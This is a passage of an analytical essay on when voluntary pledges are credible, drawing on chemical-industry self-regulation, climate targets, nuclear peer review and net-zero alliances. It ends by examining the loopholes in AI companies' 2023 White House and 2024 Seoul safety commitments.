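The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limit on how much a company could pollute. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

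Supporters of such programmes expect companies to learn from one another, adopt new norms and feel embarrassed if they fall behind. Critics expect poor performers to join for protection and then do little. To test these predictions, King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

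Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. The dirtier companies may have wanted protection from criticism, which would fit the signalling argument, or practical help reducing their emissions. King and Lenox suggest that these companies may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

Neither of King and Lenox's two tests showed that membership helped companies improve. In the first, members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size and initial performance. In the second, which controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But the second test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

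The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect on the industry as a whole.

In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to remove selection. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and measured pollution per employee, using employment as a rough substitute for output. Some of their instruments came from conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company can meet the programme's standards more cheaply, so its plant in Louisiana is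 also more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana.

This works only if Dow does not also transfer its cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested their instruments statistically, but such tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared plants in Responsible Care with similar plants outside the programme and found that participation did not, on average, reduce air pollution per employee, weighted for toxicity. In several versions of the analysis, participation raised this measure by 7 to 9 per cent. The measure was falling by about 6 per cent a year across all plants, so such an increase would cancel more than a year of progress. A small group of plants appeared to improve because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse. A simple comparison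 would have made the programme look very successful, because during the 1990s the same measure fell by 11.8 per cent a year among participants and by 2.6 per cent among non-participants.

The industry later tightened the rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to Lenox's research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Both studies used data from before these changes, so they can't show whether outside checks improved the programme. Whether such checks help may depend on what the checkers examine, since a company can have a well-documented management system and still emit a great deal.

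### Toxic chemicals, electric utilities and sulphur

Other programmes set more specific targets. In 1991, the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The EPA measured cuts from 1988, so those made in the three years before the programme began also counted.

The evidence on the 33/50 programme is mixed. National releases of the targeted chemicals reached the 50 per cent goal a year early, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that the decline largely continued an earlier trend and that participation did not significantly reduce releases. Innes and Sam found that participants did reduce their pollution, and that regulators rewarded them with fewer inspections.

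An average can also hide differences among the signatories. In the Climate Challenge programme, which ran from 1995 to 2000, American electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found no significant difference in emissions reductions between participants as a whole and non-participants. But utilities that joined early reduced their emissions more than those that joined late, which could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much themselves.

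The early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their state governments. That pressure may have encouraged them to join and to cut emissions, so their better results do not show that joining early makes a company improve.

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) found that countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur cut their emissions substantially, but they found no discernible effect of the protocol itself after allowing for differences between these countries and others. The experts Helm and Sprinz interviewed had credited the protocol with 8 percentage points of the region's 49 per cent cut.

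The two findings do not necessarily conflict. The experts estimated the effect on the whole region, including countries that did not sign. If the negotiations produced better science or put pressure on every government, emissions would also have fallen in countries that stayed out, and a comparison between ratifiers and others would miss that benefit. Or the experts may have given the protocol too much credit.

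### Which programmes appear to work

In a broader review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies and concluded that treaties on trade and finance generally worked as intended, but that those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice they found that might make the less successful treaties more effective. Their review covers binding treaties, so voluntary pledges may well do worse, and it cannot remove selection effects that the original studies missed.

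Article VIII, which concerns finance, fits this pattern. The IMF screened countries before they signed and published data on their restrictions afterwards, so investors could see when a government broke its promise. Responsible Care before 2002 had no comparable screening of polluters, outside verification or credible threat of expulsion, and it set no emissions level that companies had to reach. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, which encourages free-riding.

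The American nuclear industry had a similar reputation problem but a stronger programme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could rely on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act against a company that ignored it. It gave the commission its own assessments twice, and on one of those occasions the commission ordered a shutdown.

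The nuclear industry was also smaller and faced less competition, so the threat of government action may not explain all of the difference. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from informed outsiders, but they treated this as a hypothesis. The results of 33/50 suggest that a numerical target and public data do not guarantee a clear effect.

Measuring results at least makes it possible to detect failure. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other companies because American law required both to report their toxic emissions. They wrote that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

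## What a voluntary target needs to be credible

Researchers needed years of emissions data to find that Responsible Care, which had no outside checks before 2002, had not made its members cleaner. Customers, investors and governments often have to decide whether to rely on a promise before its deadline, when there are no results to study. They can still study its wording and the incentives of whoever made it.

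A promise is credible to an informed outsider only if the actor can do what it promised, others would notice a breach, and breaking the promise would leave the actor worse off than keeping it.

Detection and cost work together. Suppose mill A would save 3 million dollars by dumping its waste in breach of its promise, and would lose orders worth 5 million if its customers found out. If they have an even chance of finding out, the mill expects to lose 2.5 million, so dumping pays. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected loss is 4 million, and the mill does better by keeping its word. In general, breaking a promise pays when

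K > p × L

where K is what the actor saves by breaking it, p is the chance that others notice, and L is what the actor loses if they do.

A penalty can't make a company meet a target that it is unable to meet. If the only supplier of the filter a mill needs goes bankrupt, the mill will miss its target even if it faces a fine of 20 million. A cautious mill that foresees this won't sign the agreement.

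### Costs paid now and costs paid on backing down

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why an actor might want to face a penalty for changing its mind. In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than 16,000 dollars for a house. Saying so is not enough, because the seller knows he would pay more if he had to. But the buyer could sign an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Schelling made a similar point about companies, which would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts if nobody could sue them.

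In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways governments can show that they mean what they say. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money that it can't recover whatever happens next, such as by moving troops to a border. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to face a penalty only if it backs down, such as by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Sunk costs may show that a government cares, but once it has spent the money, backing down is as attractive as before.

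Suppose keeping its promise would cost mill A $3 million and breaking it would cost $1 million in lost orders. The mill has $4 million to spend on making the promise more believable.

| What the mill does with 4 million dollars | Later cost of keeping the promise | Later cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 million | 1 million | Breaks it |
| Advertises the promise, without affecting future orders | 3 million | 1 million | Breaks it |
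| Deposits the money, to forfeit if it misses the target | 3 million | 5 million | Keeps it |
| Buys equipment that makes treatment cheaper | 0.5 million | 1 million | Keeps it |

The equipment is a sunk cost too, but it works because it changes the mill's later incentives. Harstad finds the same effect in a model of climate treaties. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from burning fossil fuels in breach of a treaty, so countries may have reason to invest more in renewables than they would if everyone could be trusted. He also finds that countries that have already invested tend to get tougher terms in the next negotiation, because they can cut emissions cheaply. This discourages them from investing beforehand.

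Few companies back a pledge with a cash deposit. More often they risk their reputation, but this holds them to the pledge only if it is clear enough for others to tell when they have broken it.

### A minimum list

Most of the failures described so far suggest something the pledge should have included. The list below would suit a pledge about pollution, carbon or the testing of AI models.

| What the promise needs | Failure it prevents |
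|---|---|
| A stated baseline | The actor takes credit for changes that were coming anyway |
| An action that an outsider can judge done or not done | Nobody can say whether the actor broke the promise |
| Full scope | The actor moves the harm to a place the promise doesn't cover |
| A deadline with interim steps | Managers leave the work to their successors |
| A plan and a responsible person | Everyone supports the target and nobody works on it |
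| Regular public reporting | The target disappears before anyone asks about it |
| Independent verification with access | The actor marks its own work |
| A consequence for failure | Breaking the promise costs less than keeping it |
| A rule against quiet weakening | The actor replaces a hard target with an easier one just before missing it |

For the first item, the mill has to publish both its discharge in the year it signed and an estimate, with reasons, of what it would discharge without the pledge.

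A target needs full scope because a mill could otherwise meet it by paying a contractor to tip its waste into the same lake. Climate accounting divides a company's emissions into three scopes. *Scope 1* emissions come from its own chimneys and vehicles, *scope 2* from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and *scope 3* from everything else in its value chain, including its suppliers and the customers who use its products. An oil company that counted only scopes 1 and 2 would leave out the emissions from customers burning its oil.

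Interim steps let outsiders find out early whether an actor is serious. Similarly, Schelling recommended breaking a large exchange into small ones, because cheating on one puts the later ones at risk. But very short commitments have a drawback. In Harstad's model, a longer commitment gives countries time to invest in new technology, although nobody knows today what the right limits will be several decades from now. A distant goal with nearer targets along the way is a reasonable compromise.

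An inspector also needs to be able to arrive unannounced and take her own samples. If she sees only the figures that the mill sends, she can check the arithmetic but will not find an unreported second pipe.

A rule against quietly weakening a target can still allow changes. If the mill learns that its filter releases something worse than the original pollutant, it should be free to stop using the filter. The rule could require the mill to announce a change before it takes effect, give its reasons, and keep publishing its results against the old target until the original deadline.

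### What published criteria ask for

The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) is one of the fullest attempts to define a credible voluntary target. The UN Secretary-General asked 17 experts to recommend rules for the net-zero pledges of companies, financial institutions, cities and regions. They thought some of those making pledges had underestimated the task, while others may have wanted only good publicity and never intended to keep their promises. A third of the world's largest listed companies had made net-zero commitments, but only half of those showed how the targets fitted into their business strategy.

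Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that began in 2020, sums up its requirements as pledge, plan, proceed, publish and persuade. Members must pledge to reach net zero by 2050 at the latest and set an interim target, publish a plan within a year, act immediately, report annually, and bring their lobbying into line with their goal. Companies join through partner organizations, so the checking depends largely on those partners.

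One such partner, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), is a charity that validates companies' climate targets. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), Version 2.0 of its net-zero standard takes effect on 31 January 2027, but companies can keep submitting targets under the older rules for another year. The table compares the new standard with the expert group's recommendations.

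| Item on the list | UN High-Level Expert Group | SBTi, Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Results compared with a starting figure | Starting year with the most recent comprehensive data |
| Action that outsiders can judge | Cuts in total emissions | Emissions cuts or alternatives, such as a rising share of suppliers on a path to net zero |
| Scope | Entire value chain | All of scopes 1 and 2, and the significant parts of scope 3, with some exclusions |
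| Deadline and steps | Net zero by 2050, with targets every five years | Five-year targets |
| Plan and responsible person | Public plan, linked to executives' pay | Transition plan and board accountability |
| Public reporting | Every year | Every year |
| Verification | By independent third parties | Third-party assurance, required of larger companies |
| Consequence for failure | Alliances remove members after trying to help them comply | New targets that address the gap |
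| Rule against quiet weakening | Company explains changes to its plan every year | Significant changes can require a new validation |

Both sets of criteria compare a company's results with a starting year, not with what it would have emitted without the target. Because SBTi uses a recent year, a company can no longer meet much of a new target with cuts it made a decade ago, but it can still count cuts it was about to make anyway.

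The expert group also included two rules that the minimum list lacks. Companies may not lobby against climate policy, directly or through a trade association, and they may not count carbon credits towards their own interim targets. The lobbying rule addresses companies that promise to cut emissions while trying to defeat laws that would require them to.

The expert group and SBTi differ most on what happens after a failure. The expert group found that few voluntary initiatives had a clear way to remove members that failed to meet their commitments, and it recommended that all of them adopt one. SBTi describes a process of continuous improvement, in which a company whose emissions exceed its target sets new targets that account for the gap and stays in the framework. This follows the managerial school's view that those who fall short need help more than punishment. It may keep a company working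 on its emissions after a bad five years, but a company that can always start again has less reason to fear missing a target.

Failure should at least be easier to see under the new standard. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, note that the initiative used to validate targets only before companies acted on them, but will now also assess the results at the end of each five-year cycle. Larger members will need third-party assurance for that assessment, which should make it harder for them to let a target disappear, as 320 companies did in 2020.

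Hans and Mooldijk regard the new version as a mature framework, but they are troubled by how much choice it gives companies. Long-term net-zero targets, compulsory under the old rules, are now optional. Two companies in the same industry can set different kinds of scope 3 target that outsiders will struggle to compare. An earlier draft would have required large users of electricity to match their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour, which would have stopped a company from claiming that its factory ran on last summer's solar power on a winter night. The final version requires these companies only to report their hourly figures.

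The expert group did not think better criteria would be enough. It called verifying and enforcing voluntary pledges "challenging" and noted that many large private and state-owned companies had made no pledge. It wanted governments to turn the criteria into regulation, starting with the largest corporate emitters.

### Rating national targets

Governments make net-zero promises too, and outsiders can rate these without waiting until 2050. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues assessed whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether policies already in force put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. The European Union passed all three tests, so its target was rated "higher confidence". Countries that did less well on any test were rated "lower" or "much lower".

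About 90 per cent of the targets fell into the two weaker groups. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, were both rated "lower", according to Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023), which also listed Australia among the laggards. Australia had put its target into law, so a law alone was not enough for a high rating.

Rogelj and colleagues then estimated how much the world would warm, depending on which promises countries kept.

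| Promises that countries keep | Median estimate of warming |
|---|---|
| None beyond policies already in force | 2.6°C |
| Net-zero targets rated "higher" | 2.4°C |
| Net-zero targets rated "higher" or "lower" | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all shorter-term Paris pledges | 1.7°C at its peak |

Someone who believes every net-zero target will expect half a degree less warming than someone who believes only the most credible ones. The range around these central estimates is wide. Even if countries keep the "higher" targets, there is a one in ten chance of 3.2 degrees of warming.

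Rogelj and colleagues argue that a law protects a target against a change of government, which makes the target harder to abandon. A plan shows whether a country knows how to reach its target. Falling emissions are evidence that it has begun, and they are harder to fake than a plan. But nobody can yet compare ratings based on these tests with the results, since most of the targets are decades away. A country's emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to its promise, such as the closure of old factories.

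### An experiment with pledges and grades

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested in a laboratory whether the kind of review used under the Paris Agreement makes people contribute more. In the experiment, 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played for real money in groups of five.

Each player received 5 black poker chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth 1 euro each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost 20 euros, which stood for a climate catastrophe. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points, so a group that contributed all 100 was safe. The group had only 25 black chips, so players had to give up some of the more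 valuable red ones to get past 50.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has passed 50, another red chip lowers each player's expected loss by 40 cents and pays each of them 5 cents. The contributor gets back 45 cents for each euro, while the group gains 2.25 euros. Players also had 19 euros that they could lose but not contribute. Each player went home with 24 euros if all five contributed everything, and with 14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

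The players first proposed targets for the group, and the middle proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two rounds. Neither targets nor pledges were binding, but everyone could see what everyone else had proposed, pledged and given. In some groups, the players also graded one another from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), as German schools do. Depending on the group, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

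People promised more than they gave, whether or not they graded one another. According to slides by Barrett (2015), groups without grading set an average target of 84 chips, pledged 74.7 and contributed 58.1. Grading raised proposed targets by about 13 chips when it came after the pledges or at the end, and it also appeared to raise pledges. It had much less effect on contributions. When players graded one another before contributing or between rounds, the difference in contributions was not statistically significant. When they did so at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher, which reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, but this result was only borderline significant.

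Each version of the experiment had only nine or ten groups, and they varied enormously, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The statistical analysis suggests that any effect on contributions was indirect. Players who expected grades proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Players who pledged more, and who expected more of others, tended to contribute more.

Early contributions separated the successful groups from the unsuccessful ones better than their targets did. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and six contributed 50 or fewer. The eleven had set targets only about a tenth higher than the six, but their members gave more than twice as much in the first round, an average of 12.6 chips against 5.8. One or two free riders were usually enough to ruin a group's result, because others gave less once they saw how little the free riders had given. This supports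 asking for interim steps, though the willing players might have done well under any rules.

The grades are a reason not to rely on self-assessment. In every version, players graded themselves more generously than the others graded them. When grading took place at the end, the average was 2.4 for self-grades and 3.6 for grades from others. Once players could see what others had done, they judged them by that. In grades given between rounds, a large pledge earned no credit. In grades given at the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more was graded worse.

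Real governments may care more about the judgment of voters, journalists and trading partners than a student cares about a stranger's grade. But some things were also easier in the experiment than in climate policy, since every player saw exactly what the others had given and all pledges were in the same unit. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm and recommended combining it with other measures instead of abandoning it.

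### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies undergo a much more thorough review. All operators of commercial reactors in the United States belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who have the knowledge and access to identify a badly run control room. They spend days watching operators at work, interviewing them and examining records.

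The institute then rates the plant. A mutual insurer owned by the nuclear companies requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The companies' chief executives also learn at a private meeting how the plants compare, so the head of a poorly rated plant has to face the others. The others care because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all reactors, and because American law makes every operator contribute to the damages if the claims exceed the responsible plant's own insurance. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

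The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO, the industry's own inspection body, depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made too few improvements. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its senior managers, and the president and the chairman soon left.

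INPO does not publish its evaluations, so it lacks one item on the minimum list. Its defenders argue that staff speak more openly to inspectors when their words will not be published. Secrecy is less harmful here than in most voluntary programmes because the insurer, the other operators and the regulator can learn what the inspectors found, and each can penalise a poor performer. The public still has to trust that they do. A company that kept its audits secret from everyone able to penalise it would give outsiders no reason to believe it.

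Other industries may find the arrangement hard to copy. Nuclear companies had few secrets to protect from one another when the institute began, since most sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices. Companies that compete for the same customers would be more reluctant to let a rival's engineers into their facilities.

### Do strict criteria drive members away?

An alliance that checks its members' work and expels those that fail may attract few members. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks set up under UN auspices in 2021, seems at first to be an example. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed into line with net zero by 2050. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024.

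The alliance tried to keep banks by asking less of them. In April 2025, it issued more flexible guidance, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and stopped requiring members to align their lending with a warming limit of 1.5 degrees. Large banks kept leaving, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS that summer. In August, the alliance paused its activities and asked the remaining members whether to replace it with a set of guidelines without a membership. They agreed, and it closed on 3 October 2025.

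The timing suggests that strict criteria were not the main problem. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that banks left as some American lawmakers alleged that membership violated antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A looser target does little for a bank that is worried about a lawsuit over its membership. Banks may also have lost interest in a climate promise once it no longer won them political approval, which would fit the motives for signing described earlier.

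Events in 2022 support the objection better. Several large American banks reportedly threatened to leave the alliance's umbrella organization over Race to Zero's criteria on fossil fuels. They feared legal trouble then too. The umbrella organization soon stopped requiring its members to take part in Race to Zero. So the campaign did lose some influence because of its criteria, although it is hard to separate the banks' dislike of the rules from their fear of being sued for following them together.

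When a group loosens its criteria, investors learn less from a firm's membership, even if the change keeps members from leaving. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, suspended its operations in January 2025 after BlackRock left. In October, it said it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

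A smaller club may achieve more than a larger one. If 150 banks each cut their financed emissions by 1 unit, the total cut is 150 units, but if 40 banks each cut 5 units, the total is 200. However, a borrower refused by one of the 40 can go to a bank outside the club. If half of the cuts were lost in this way, the smaller club would achieve only 100 units. The larger group could also lose some of its cuts this way, but borrowers would have fewer other banks to go to because most banks would be members.

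Barrett and Dannenberg considered a club for countries because their experiment showed how much damage free riders can do. They warned that a climate club cannot stop outsiders from benefiting from its emissions cuts. It therefore needs a benefit reserved for members, such as a trade arrangement or a new technology, to persuade others to join and do their share. INPO's members get such a benefit through their insurance. The banking alliance offered mainly guidance and a good reputation, and banks could use the guidance without being members.

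Strict criteria are therefore easier to defend when members get something that outsiders cannot have, or when the club is meant to show who is serious. When outsiders can take over the business that members turn away, a broad agreement with modest terms can achieve more than a strict one, as it can among states when many would otherwise stay out.

### Credible but shallow

A pledge can include every item on the minimum list and still require no cut in pollution beyond what was already expected. Suppose mill A publishes a pledge stating that, without one, it would expect to discharge 92 tonnes a year four years from now. It promises to discharge no more than 96 tonnes a year after two years and no more than 92 after four, counting all its pipes and contractors. The operations director is responsible for a published plan. An outside laboratory takes samples without warning and publishes the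 results every three months. If the mill misses the target, it forfeits a $4 million deposit. It will announce any change to the pledge a year in advance.

An informed outsider should find this pledge highly credible, but its depth is zero. The stated baseline makes this easy to see, but only for a reader who compares it with the target. If the mill had published its current discharge of 100 tonnes as the baseline, as most climate standards allow, the same pledge would have looked like a cut of 8 per cent.

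Strict procedures can encourage shallow targets. The deposit makes a mill more likely to keep its promise, but with 4 million dollars at stake, the mill also has a strong reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Rogelj and colleagues, defending targets that look doubtful today, similarly argue that a target whose achievement is "a foregone conclusion" adds no ambition.

SBTi tries to prevent shallow targets by comparing them with the cuts needed to limit global warming. This rules out the emptiest promises, but the targets it approves still vary widely. Under its older rules, SBTi validated the 2030 and 2050 targets of the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein as consistent with 1.5 degrees, which put Shein in the same category as H&M Group. Hans and Mooldijk see substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' climate strategies, and they expect the flexibility in the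 new version of the rules to produce similar results.

A benchmark of this kind also measures a target's ambition but not its depth, meaning how much the target makes a company change its plans. A power company whose old coal plants are about to close because they are unprofitable may meet a steep target without changing any of its plans.

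## What AI developers have promised since 2023

An outsider can judge the credibility and depth of AI companies' promises, as with mill A's pledge. The companies signed the three main joint texts at the White House in 2023, around a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text, which uses the terms *red-teaming* and *weights*. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it can go wrong. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

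| Promise | Room that the wording leaves |
|---|---|
| Red-team models, with insiders and outsiders | Only before "major" public releases |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | "Work toward" sharing, and set up or join a forum |
| Protect unreleased weights | Insider-threat protection need only match what the company gives its other most valuable secrets |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Any bounty, contest or prize will do |
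| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Only for systems introduced after the company has developed its marking method |
| Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Only for "significant" releases, and without test results too dangerous to publish |
| Prioritize research on risks to society | "Commit generally", with no amount |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | "Support" research, with no amount |

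The promise to mark AI-generated content covers only systems that a company introduces after its marking method is ready. The text sets no deadline for the method, so a company could work on it for ten years without breaking the promise.

The promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others listed in the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, concluded that the commitments applied only to the next generation of models. The promises on red-teaming and public reports therefore did not cover the models people were using that summer.

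It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the promises cover more models as time passes, because every serious model will eventually beat GPT-4. If it meant the day of release, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to red-team anything.

In September, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build the industry's most powerful model. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. For example, if a company's best model scored 70 on some measure of capability, the commitments would cover a new model that scored 80, even if the industry's best scored 100.

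| Score of the trailing company's new model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 90 | Not covered | Covered |
| 105 | Covered | Covered |

The September wording covers more of a trailing company's models. It still excludes a new model that is weaker than the company's best, even one that is cheaper and used by far more people.

The September text also added qualifications. For example, companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", so a company could narrow its duty to share by signing a confidentiality agreement. They would consider biological or cyber risks only "where relevant" to what the model could do. Such qualifications make sense for a company that makes photo-editing software, but each company decides for itself what is relevant.

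Apple signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions before scoring anyone. They also noted that some promises hardly applied to some signatories, since a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few model weights to protect.

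Some of the signatories were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described red-teaming by more than 50 outside experts, and in April the company began paying outsiders who found security flaws, though not those who found ways to make a model ignore its rules. Companies also had commercial reasons to guard their weights and to sell AI for medical research. Sharing information with competitors and marking AI-generated images probably required more of them. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The timing suggests a connection with the pledge, though the four companies may have planned the forum anyway.

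No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises. The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Wang and colleagues observe that the promises outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which was later rescinded.

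### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, promised much more than the White House commitments of 2023. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists 16 signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven made the list far more international: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), xAI (United States) and Zhipu (China). According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organizations had joined by February 2025.

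The signatories repeated most of the White House list, though this added little for the nine companies that had already signed it. The new part was the *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Each company promised to publish one by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. It would also assign people and money to the work.

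In their boldest promise, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. The White House text of 2023 never requires a company to hold back a model.

The commitment to publish a framework required nothing new of some companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The negotiations may have led Google to publish sooner, just as the prospect of accepting Article VIII may have led some governments to act sooner. Companies without a framework, such as Naver and Samsung, still had to produce one.

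### How much a promise not to deploy demands

The value of the promise to hold back a model depends on who controls the threshold. Suppose a company calls a risk intolerable if a model helps more than 20 in 100 untrained volunteers complete a laboratory step towards making a dangerous virus. Its next model helps 30 in 100, or 25 with safeguards, and the engineers have no further ideas for lowering the number. Selling the model would bring in 2 billion dollars in its first year.

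If the company fixed its threshold in advance and can't change it, it has to give up 2 billion dollars. Few voluntary pledges of any kind require so much. If the company is allowed to raise the threshold to 26, it can sell the model and still comply in full. It then loses only the time it takes to write an explanation, and perhaps some goodwill.

The Seoul text is closer to the second case. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they announce the changes and give reasons. This prevents a company from weakening its framework without saying so. But the company doesn't have to announce the change before it takes effect or keep reporting against the old threshold, both of which the minimum list would require.

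A company could also make the promise easy to keep by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. Or it could judge its safeguards generously, because the text lets companies go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. The text says thresholds should be defined with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto. It also says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but not who should assess it.

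Some flexibility is reasonable, because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure most of these risks well, and a company that wrote down a bad test should be able to replace it. The Seoul text treats tightening a threshold and loosening it alike. A rule could instead let a company tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only with an outside body's agreement.

A company that kept a strict version of the promise would also be like the only mill that treats its waste. It would lose customers to competitors with higher thresholds, and the Seoul text contains no penalty for those competitors. If the enforcement school is right about treaties, companies in this position will choose lax thresholds or loosen strict ones when they begin to cost money.

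### China and India

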